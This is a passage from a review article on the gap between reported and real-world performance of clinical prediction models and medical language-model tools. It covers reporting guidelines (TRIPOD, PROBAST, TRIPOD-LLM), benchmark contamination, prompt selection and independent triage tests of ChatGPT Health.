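Even within one company, the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half. Some of the larger losses may be due more to the tests than to Epic's models. Two of the three studies of the mortality model included only cancer patients and got AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third, in older adults generally, got 0.82. The pooled sepsis figure also rests on less evidence than it seems to, because nine of its 11 results come from Lyons and colleagues and the other two come from Michigan studies whose patients overlap.

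The sepsis case shows that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a model whose reported AUC doesn't describe how well it warns doctors of sepsis they don't already know about. Hospitals can't use this case to work out how much to deduct from another vendor's reported AUC. Patel and colleagues reviewed only Epic's products, and they warn that publication bias may have made their pooled figures too high. For a product this widely used, publication bias could also make the figures too low, because a large failure makes a more interesting paper than a confirmation.

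## Do TRIPOD and its companion guidelines narrow the gap?

Reporting guidelines make it easier to see why a model's performance fell, but there is little evidence that they have made the fall smaller. The main one is TRIPOD, a checklist for papers that develop or validate a prediction model, first published in January 2015. The Tufts registry, the largest source of figures on the gap, can't show whether TRIPOD helped, because the models in the registry date from 1990 to March 2015. The remaining evidence is indirect and concerns whether authors follow the guidelines and whether models built with better methods lose less performance when others test them.

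### What authors should report

The 2015 checklist has 37 items. Twenty-five apply to every study, six only to studies that develop a model, and six only to validations. The 2015 statement also sorts studies by the data used to test the model.

| Type | What the researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Develop a model and test it on the same patients | Apparent performance |
| 1b | Develop a model on all the patients, then use bootstrapping or cross-validation | Internal validation |
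| 2a | Split the patients at random into a development part and a test part | Internal validation |
| 2b | Split the patients by date or place | Temporal or geographic validation |
| 3 | Develop a model on one dataset and test it on a separate one | External validation by the developers |
| 4 | Test an existing model on separate data | External validation, often independent |

Naming the type is more informative than calling a model "validated", which could mean anything from 1b to 4.

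Collins and colleagues replaced the 2015 checklist in April 2024 with TRIPOD+AI, which covers regression and machine learning. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems, and many are almost unchanged. The additions include items on protocols, registration, code sharing, fairness between groups of patients, and patient involvement in the research. A separate 13-item list covers abstracts.

Several TRIPOD items concern causes of the validation gap. Authors should report where, when and how they recruited patients and which treatments the patients received. If they test a model on new patients, they should compare the important predictors and the outcome with those in the development data. Readers can then judge roughly whether case mix could explain a fall in the c-statistic. The checklist does not include the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, which Debray and colleagues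 wanted developers to publish for this purpose.

Authors should also define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and say how and when they assessed it. If Epic had reported this for its sepsis model, every reader would have known that the company identified cases from billing codes. But no item specifically covers which scores to count when a model produces a new one every few minutes, although this choice greatly changed the AUC of Epic's model.

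The items relevant to optimism cover the initial choice of predictors, any selection before modelling, every model-building step and the method of internal validation. Calibration appears as an example in an item on performance measures, but that item covers the measures the authors used, so a paper that never checked calibration could arguably satisfy it. Developers should also provide the formula, the code or an online interface for running the model, and state any restrictions on access. A company could therefore let outsiders test its model through an online interface without revealing the formula.

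A paper can follow the whole TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a poor model, because the checklist covers what authors should report, not how they should do the research. Authors who had no protocol satisfy the protocol item by saying so. Authors who admit that they left predictor selection out of their bootstrap help the reader, but the admission doesn't make the corrected AUC more accurate.

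Better reporting can still narrow the gap by leading developers to publish a c-statistic corrected for optimism instead of the apparent one, but this would not improve the model.

### Rating the risk of bias

PROBAST, first published in 2019, is a tool for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have distorted its results. Reviewers answer 20 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. If any answer is "no", they normally rate the whole study at high risk of bias.

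The 2019 version of PROBAST used one rating for two problems, a badly built model and a biased test. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) separates them, with 16 questions on the quality of development and 18 on the risk of bias in evaluation. Suppose a team builds a model on 200 patients after trying 57 predictors, and other researchers then test it carefully on 10,000 new patients and get a disappointing c-statistic. That result is trustworthy even though the model was poorly developed.

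Some of the evaluation questions address errors described earlier. Reviewers check whether the researchers relied only on apparent performance, whether information leaked between the training and test data, and whether they repeated every modelling step in each bootstrap resample. They also check whether doctors would have the predictors when they need the prediction, and the model that predicted hypertension from patients' blood-pressure drugs would fail this check.

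### Do the ratings predict the fall?

Models with a low risk of bias lost almost no discrimination in external validation, but very few models were rated low risk. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, rated all 556 models in the Tufts registry that had at least one external validation. The full 2019 tool can take an hour per model, so they used a short form with six of its questions, which takes about 15 minutes. The questions cover outcome assessment, the number of events per variable, the handling of continuous predictors, the handling of missing data, whether predictors were selected one at a time, and whether the developers corrected for optimism. In a trial on 102 models, the short form identified 96 of the 98 that the full tool put at high risk, and it put no other models at high risk.

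The table gives the median change in discrimination above chance, with the number of validations in brackets.

| New patients | High-risk models | Low-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| All | −11.7% (1,113) | −0.9% (28) |
| Related to the original patients | −8.8% (599) | −1.4% (20) |
| Distantly related | −17.4% (423) | +4.2% (6) |

After adjustment for patient similarity, sample size and many other features, the average difference between the groups was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6).

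The low-risk figures come from only 28 validations, and the low-risk models were probably also developed on more data. Two of the short form's six questions don't apply when a dataset has enough events per variable, so a low rating partly reflects dataset size. Correcting for optimism also lowers the AUC that developers report, which makes the drop at external validation smaller. Some of the low-risk group's advantage may therefore come from lower reported AUCs rather than better models.

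The rating is also of limited use to a hospital choosing between models, since 95% of them were rated at high risk. Within that group, a quarter of the validations showed a loss of at least a third, and another quarter showed a gain of 2.6% or more. Models that failed fewer of the six questions generally lost less, so the number of failures may be more informative than the overall rating.

Reviewers don't always agree on the overall rating either. In the trial on 102 models, two reviewers using the full tool gave the same rating 90% of the time, but they would often agree by chance because nearly every model was at high risk. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

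### What TRIPOD-LLM adds

A study of a language-model tool has to describe details that a regression formula doesn't have, such as the wording of the prompt. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, January 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to cover them. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task, such as whether the model summarises records or answers questions.

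Authors should give the model's name, version and last date of training. For a closed model, which its supplier can change without notice, they should also give the date they ran it. They should report the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and test data, which helps readers judge the risk of contamination. Where the study design calls for it, they should describe the prompts (the instructions given to the model) and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary between runs. Authors who used prompts should always explain how they chose them and which data they used to develop them. A team that rewrote its prompt until the score on the test questions improved has overfitted to those questions, even though it never changed the model's weights.

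Grading needs similar detail, because two doctors may disagree about whether a written answer is safe. Authors should report the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. They should also describe any model that labelled data, which presumably includes an LLM judge.

TRIPOD-LLM, which extends TRIPOD+AI, is less demanding in some respects. Under TRIPOD+AI, every study should report whether it had a protocol and whether the authors registered it. Under TRIPOD-LLM, this applies only to evaluations in healthcare settings, so a team that ran a model on ten benchmarks and published the best three results would not have to mention a protocol. TRIPOD-LLM also has no item that names calibration or confidence intervals. Gallifant and colleagues planned for an expert panel to review the checklist every three months, so later versions may fill these gaps.

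### What would a developer's announcement leave blank?

The closest evidence comes from the documentation Epic gives its customers. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 guidelines into 220 distinct items and checked them against the documents for 12 widely used Epic models, as of March 2021. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it.

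All 12 documents gave an AUC and described internal validation. Only four described an external validation, and none included a calibration plot or a confidence interval. These counts are generous, because the reviewers gave credit when they were unsure. Epic added confidence intervals and details about missing data after discussing an early version of the paper with Lu and colleagues, so outside scrutiny can improve a vendor's documents.

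A public announcement is usually shorter than a customer manual. An announcement of a language-model tool would normally name the model, the benchmark and the score. Going by Epic's documents, these items are the most likely to be missing:

| Item | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the training text and test questions | Whether the model could have seen the questions before |
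| Full prompts and how the developers chose them | Whether they tuned the prompts on the test questions |
| Settings and consistency between runs | Whether the score is typical or the best of several |
| Graders, their instructions and their agreement | Whether other graders would give the same score |
| Source and make-up of the test cases | Whether the cases resemble a hospital's own patients |

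This list is inferred from one vendor's older products, and some developers publish long technical reports that fill several of these gaps. A journal can require a completed checklist before it publishes a paper, but a company that announces a tool on its own website faces no such requirement, whatever its legal duties as a manufacturer.

### Do researchers follow the guidelines?

Academic papers leave many items unreported too. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a June 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, could extract an AUC from 64 of them. Only 38 reported calibration, and three evaluated a model prospectively. Reporting was better among the 19 studies reviewed in *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury*, also from June 2026, where the median study reported 74% of the applicable TRIPOD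 items.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (February 2026) found much lower rates in 53 studies. Regression studies covered 38% of TRIPOD on average, and machine-learning studies covered 28% of TRIPOD+AI. The comparison is not quite fair, because the machine-learning studies were scored against a longer checklist that didn't exist in the early years of the pandemic. Reviewers can also score the same item more or less strictly, which makes percentages from different reviews hard to compare. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system to address this.

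Comparisons over time are better evidence of whether the guidelines changed reporting, and they found only small changes. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 orthopaedic surgery abstracts from before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from after it. The share that gave the numbers of both participants and events rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance. No abstract in either period met all four of the review's criteria, and few gave confidence intervals or a registration number. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* assessed adherence to the original TRIPOD checklist, which had had longer to take effect, but median adherence was 43.9% in 2011–2015 and 46.7% in 2016–2020.

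For language models, the largest review is from radiology. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers 246 studies published between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Every study named the model, but only 28% gave the exact version, 36% the date of use, 41% the full prompts and 23% the number of times the researchers put each question to the model. If another team later gets a lower score, it often can't tell whether the cause is a different version, a different prompt or different patients.

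The share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 52% to 30% after July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because authors whose papers came out by December 2024 had probably done most of the work before they could have read it. A smaller review from September 2025, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found similar omissions, including details of the data and prompts.

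### Should journals require an external validation?

Some journals ask papers that present a new model to include an external validation. Van Calster and colleagues questioned this rule in 2023 because it may encourage authors to report a favourable result from a single setting.

The covid-19 model described earlier shows roughly how much selective reporting could inflate a result. Its pooled c-statistic was 0.77 in 24 cohorts. If its developers had tested it in five outside cohorts and published only the best result, the published c-statistic would have been about 0.83 on average. That figure would be accurate for the chosen cohort but a poor guide to how the model would perform at the next hospital.

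Van Calster and colleagues also criticise the practice of calling a model validated if the confidence interval for its c-statistic in new patients includes the original value. Small studies have wide intervals, so a model passes this test more easily with fewer patients.

The Tufts group found better results in papers by the models' own developers. Selection could explain this, but so could developers' tendency to test on patients similar to those in their development data.

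The main argument for the rule is that a later test will probably never happen. Arshi and colleagues put the chance of one within ten years at 16%. Whittle, Legha and colleagues, who study cancer models, call external validation essential for judging whether a model works in other settings. Bootstrapping can't replace it. The rule might also improve reporting. In the obstetric review, papers that both developed and validated a model covered 68% of the checklist, compared with 45% for papers that only developed one, although more careful teams may be more likely both to validate their models and to report them fully.

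Journals could keep the rule but leave much less room for selection by asking authors to register the outside dataset before testing the model, or to report every dataset they tried. Developers with data from several hospitals can also leave out each hospital in turn, build the model on the others, test it on the one left out, and publish all the results, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. Without such safeguards, one external validation in a development paper is still better than none, but a hospital should treat the result as closer to the best it can expect than to the average.

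## Which causes of the gap carry over to language models?

Most causes of the validation gap have a counterpart in language-model tools, but the relative sizes of their effects seem to differ. In the best medical data, contamination probably adds only a few points to a benchmark score. Scores can change by tens of points when a model has to gather the patient's information itself instead of reading a complete case.

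| Cause in clinical prediction models | Counterpart in language-model tools | How alike they are |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that fit chance patterns | Contamination | Similar effect, different mechanism |
| Modelling choices made after seeing the results | Prompts, settings or models chosen on the test itself | Very alike |
| Case mix | Mix of questions | Very alike |
| Predictors that doctors don't have in time | Case details that the model wouldn't have in practice | Very alike |
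| Drift | Changes of model version, outdated knowledge | Partly alike |
| Poor calibration | Misplaced confidence in the wording of an answer | Partly alike |

### Contamination

Contamination has much the same effect as optimism, since a model does better on benchmark questions it saw in training than it would on new ones. The remedies for optimism don't carry over, though. Developing a clinical model on data from more patients reduces optimism, but contamination becomes more likely as training text is added. To use Harrell's bootstrap, developers would have to retrain a language model hundreds of times, which they could hardly afford.

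Benchmark questions often appear in training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, overlap with one widely used collection of web text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a figure of 13.8% for a sample of 513 MMLU questions. In the same study, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 points when 100 questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. Indirect wording can also make a question harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

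*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more direct experiment. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on data that included three copies of six maths and science benchmarks. It scored 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on a similar amount of clean data. Accidental contamination is usually more dilute, so a gain of 11 points is probably near the high end for a model like this.

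In the most informative test of memorization on medical questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, September 2026) gave twelve models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Even if memorization explained that whole difference, it would add only about 2 points (0.26 × 7.4) to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The real contribution could be smaller, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

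Other researchers alter the questions so that a memorised answer no longer works. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 68 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. In tests run in March and April 2025, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama-3.3-70B.

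Newer models lost less accuracy in a similar test. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the correct option from 100 MedQA questions. Accuracy fell by 10 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 for Grok 4.3, 6 for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Shuffling the options made almost no difference. The test was easier than the earlier one because the prompt warned the models that the answer might not be listed. Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been defensible. When a clinician checked the 100 questions that Bedi and colleagues had altered, "none of the other answers" was clearly correct in only 68.

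### New questions

The closest counterpart to temporal validation is a test on cases published after the model's training ended. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%, and 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their training cutoff. *LiveClin* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on earlier cases and nearly 10 points lower on later ones.

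Contamination is only one possible reason for these falls. Medical guidelines change, and a model's training data can't include changes made after it was trained. Yan and colleagues found that much of the lost performance came back when they let models search medical sources, which suggests missing knowledge was part of the problem. The later cases may also have been harder. If contamination is the reason, the original score was too high, but if the model's knowledge is out of date, the score may have been accurate when the developer published it, and a search function could restore some of the lost performance.

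### Choosing prompts and settings on the test

Developers of language-model tools can pick prompts, settings and models by their test scores, just as developers of prediction models can pick predictors or cut-points that way. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), changing only the prompt style shifted a medical model's accuracy by 5.7 points on MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical entrance questions.

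*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) openly reports results chosen in this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can reason with low, medium or high effort. For 130 ophthalmology questions, the paper shows the model's best-scoring setting, which was medium, at 77.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 76.9%, so the smaller model led by one question.

Chance could easily produce a larger lead than that. With 130 questions and a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error is 3.7 points. If their errors were independent, the best of three equally good settings would score about 3 points too high on average. The actual excess would be smaller because all three settings are tested on the same questions. The same calculation gives about 1 point for the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, so selection inflates scores most in small tests, as it does with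 prediction models.

A whole field can overfit to one benchmark even if no team behaves badly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to the repeated use of a validation set. Researchers keep the methods that raise the score and drop the others, so the surviving methods come to suit that benchmark particularly well. This can happen without anyone seeing the answers, so a search for leaked questions would not detect it.

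### The mix of questions

A benchmark score depends on its questions much as a c-statistic depends on its patients. In the ophthalmology test, GPT-5.1 answered 87.2% of 39 diagnosis questions and 72.5% of 91 management questions correctly. If the two counts were swapped, the same model's overall score would rise from 76.9% to 82.8%.

The mix of questions also affects how large the gap between two models appears. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Qwen 3.7 Plus beat the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 27 points on MedQA (94.7% against 67.5%). On PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion, the difference was only 4 points. All twelve of their main models answered the same 47% of the questions correctly, so almost half of the questions did not help show which model was better.

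Exams that test both recall and clinical judgement can hide weak judgement. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a prenatal diagnosis exam on which ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions. On questions about individual patients, the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

Unlike many differences between hospitals, this one is fairly easy to correct. If the developer publishes scores by type of question, a hospital can weight them by how often its own doctors ask each type. Researchers can also write the test from local cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on 507 vignettes drawn from a pool of 5,107 clinical scenarios from Kenya.

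### How much of the case does the model see?

Epic's first sepsis model looked better when researchers counted predictions made after doctors had ordered treatment. A written case can give a language model a similar advantage. Whoever wrote the case usually knows the diagnosis and includes the findings that led to it, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom.

Exam questions also supply answer options, which no patient provides. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, the average accuracy of the twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Guessing can account for about 6 of those 31 points, because a model that knows 76% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 82%. Some questions also make little sense without options, such as one in MedMCQA that asks which of the following is not a branch of a certain artery, but the rest of the fall is harder to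 discount.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases between January and December 2025. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers revealed each case in stages and at each stage asked questions with several correct options, first about the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

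That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right 20% of the time. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. In a regression that used accuracy, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was about 21 points, which is still substantial.

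Published summaries of the study are hard to reconcile for the same reason. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, while HealthDay (2026) reports failure rates of up to almost 40% for final diagnosis. The first figure probably includes credit for partly correct answers.

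The summary score that Rao and colleagues propose, PrIME-LLM, needs similar care. It is the area of a polygon that plots accuracy at five stages, so a model that is 80% accurate at every stage scores 0.64. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64. The scores are more spread out than plain accuracy partly because area scales with the square of accuracy.

The study also can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of question type, since listing every plausible disease is a different task from naming one. Rao and colleagues switched off web search and optional reasoning, which probably lowered the scores, but the cases were public, which may have raised them.

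There was no comparison with doctors either, who also find early diagnosis hard. In a paper published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested a language model on 76 emergency department cases. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model's diagnosis at triage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Its lead was greatest when the least information was available. A model can therefore do worse with less information and still do better than a doctor who has the same information.

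A dental study offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same models on the same cases, both when they had to ask questions and when they didn't. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in November and December 2025. The leading models answered 90% to 95% of exam questions correctly. The models then talked with a simulated patient, based on 118 real case reports, and proposed a treatment plan. In a control experiment, they received the whole case at once.

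| Model | Score when it had to question the patient | Score with the full case |
|---|---|---|
| MedGPT-251130 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The difference between the columns is how much a model's score drops when it has to gather the information itself, and it ranges from 0.21 to 0.36. The remaining gap between the case scores and the exam scores is harder to interpret, because the exam scores are the share of correct answers and the case scores come from a weighted checklist. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the top-scoring model.

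Results on more recent models are less uniform. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated encounters written by clinicians. It compared diagnosis after a conversation, in which the model could also order tests, with diagnosis from a written summary of the patient's history. GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate after the conversation, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash were 34.5 and 46.2 points less accurate, respectively. GPT-5.4 may have benefited from test results that the summary did not include.

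DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed only 29.4% of these patients correctly after a conversation, although it scored 94.4% on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests. Its questions covered 87.8% of the topics the clinicians considered essential, so it seems to have gone wrong after taking the history. Difficulty using the test's software could be part of the reason.

### Changes of version

EuroSCORE drifted because patients and surgery changed while its formula stayed the same. With a language-model tool, the model can change too. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that providers update hosted models without notice, so they recorded the exact identifier and time of every request. A hospital that logs only the product's name would struggle to tell whether a sudden rise in errors came from its patients or from an update.

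The KlinikeBench results show how much versions can differ. Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement in 16.8% of the encounters, Opus 5 in 29.4% and Opus 5.5 in 28.8%. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed more patients correctly than GPT-5.4 (87.4% against 80.2%) but completed all the required tests and other actions less often (39.3% against 53.2%), so a newer version can be better at one part of the job and worse at another. These are separately named releases, and a silent update may well change less. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, 2025) tested six leading models, including GPT-5, and similarly found that newer models can be as brittle as older ones, or more so, despite higher scores.

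### Stated confidence

Language-model tools usually express confidence in words, so researchers can't check calibration directly unless they ask for a percentage with each answer. Most studies use a cruder check of whether the model sounds certain when it shouldn't.

Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether models still gave a definite answer. Graded by models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8% of replies, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. These rates depend on the grader, and clinicians were mostly stricter. Some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely, so a definite answer was not always a mistake.

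In a second test, Afrasyab removed the patient's description from MedQA questions and added an option for "not enough information". The models still picked a diagnosis or treatment 10% to 20% of the time. The same models had answered 92% to 96% of the original questions correctly, so high accuracy did not prevent overconfidence. Neither test measured whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

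### What does not carry over?

A language model has no defined development population, because nobody can list the patients behind a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers therefore cannot calculate its optimism or sort new tests by how closely they relate to its development data. Some settings are still better represented in a model's training data than others. MedGPT, a Chinese product, scored about 0.58 on the Chinese dental conversations and 0.41 on the English ones, though the two sets contained different cases.

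A general-purpose model also has the advantage of not being fitted to one hospital's patients. Unlike the hip-fracture network described earlier, it hasn't learned one hospital's practices, so they can't cause errors when it is used elsewhere. The advantage shrinks if the developer later trains the model on records from a few hospitals.

Language models also lack a fixed formula to test, because their answers depend on the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software as well as the model. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on one set of healthcare tasks rose from 15.6% to 26.7% when researchers replaced the standard software around it with a version designed for medical work. Two hospitals that use the same model can therefore have different tools. The answers are also free text that human graders or an LLM judge must grade, and the choice of grader adds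 a source of error that is absent when the outcome is a recorded death.

New versions also appear faster than researchers can publish validations. The newest models in Rao and colleagues' April 2026 paper included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. By September, Fang and colleagues had published results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An old result may underestimate how well a new version performs, but the size of the improvement depends on the task. The best score on MedQA rose from 86.5% in 2023 to 94.7% in 2026, while the best score on PubMedQA rose from 81.2% to 81.6%.

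### Why not subtract 11%?

The median cardiovascular model lost 11% of its discrimination above chance in outside tests. Applying that loss to a language model's benchmark score gives different results depending on the calculation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% on MedQA. Subtracting 11 percentage points gives 83.7%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so taking 11% off the part above chance gives 87.0%. If the questions had no answer options, chance would be close to zero and the result would be 84.3%.

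No evidence supports any of these figures. The 11% comes from comparisons in which the same formula used the same predictors to rank different patients. Exam accuracy doesn't measure ranking, and moving from an exam to a clinic changes the task as well as the patients. The losses also vary too much between models for the same deduction to suit all of them. When Fang and colleagues replaced a written history with a conversation, the change in diagnostic accuracy ranged from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 46.

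## What have independent tests of language-model tools found?

Independent tests of language-model tools have produced both alarming and reassuring results, and two tests of the same product reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement arises because the testers asked different questions, allowed different forms of answer and used different graders.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

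In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that answers the public's health questions. The following month, researchers in New York published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent evaluation of its safety.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well ChatGPT Health performs triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with measurements such as blood tests and heart rate added. They ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such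 as a lack of insurance.

Three physicians had agreed on which levels of urgency were acceptable for each vignette. Half had two acceptable levels, and ChatGPT Health did well on most of those. The table covers the other half, which had one correct level each.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
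| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% figure that made headlines represents 33 of 64 answers, all from two scenarios. One was an asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged (rated as less urgent than it was) in 28 of 32 answers. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 32. The advice mostly stayed the same across the 16 test conditions, so the 64 answers contain far less information than answers to 64 different emergencies would.

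Before publication, a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often real users get dangerous advice, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match what users ask.

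The study's comparison of the 16 conditions is less open to this objection. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13% of answers when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when nobody had. The vignettes were otherwise the same, so the result doesn't depend on whether the physicians chose the right level of urgency. Race and gender made no clear difference.

ChatGPT Health is also meant to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but it did so inconsistently in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. In one, the crisis message appeared in all 16 answers when the scenario included no measurements and in none of 16 when it did. Across the seven, the message appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the user had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the user had not. A senior author describes the alerts in Mount Sinai's press release as inverted relative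 to risk, but these rates are similar enough that the alerts seem closer to random.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the tool is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The prompts did rule out follow-up questions, because they required one letter from A to D, based only on the information given, even if the model would normally ask for more.

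Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a further reply from a member of OpenAI's health team. The team member pointed out that the missed emergencies came from two scenarios and about 85% of them from one, which matches the published counts (28 of 33). They also said that OpenAI had rerun the test, letting the model respond naturally, and that the model asked for more context in over 80% of the worrying cases.

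That last figure comes from the developer, and the quoted reply leaves out the most important result, which is whether the model gave the right advice once the patient had answered its question.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that the fixed format was needed to isolate the effect of each condition. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete information than a vignette does. The first argument is sound, but the second is doubtful because real patients can also supply missing details when asked.

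### The replication

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they worked, so they used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran two studies and got different results.

The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% when the models received a patient-style message and answered freely. The difference was much larger in one asthma case. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers, but in only 4, 6 and 0 of 25 respectively when they had to choose a letter. The other two models, both Claude, correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

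The second study tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. A language model rewrote the vignettes in words a patient might use, and a doctor checked that the facts and urgency had not changed.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Advice in the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
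| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

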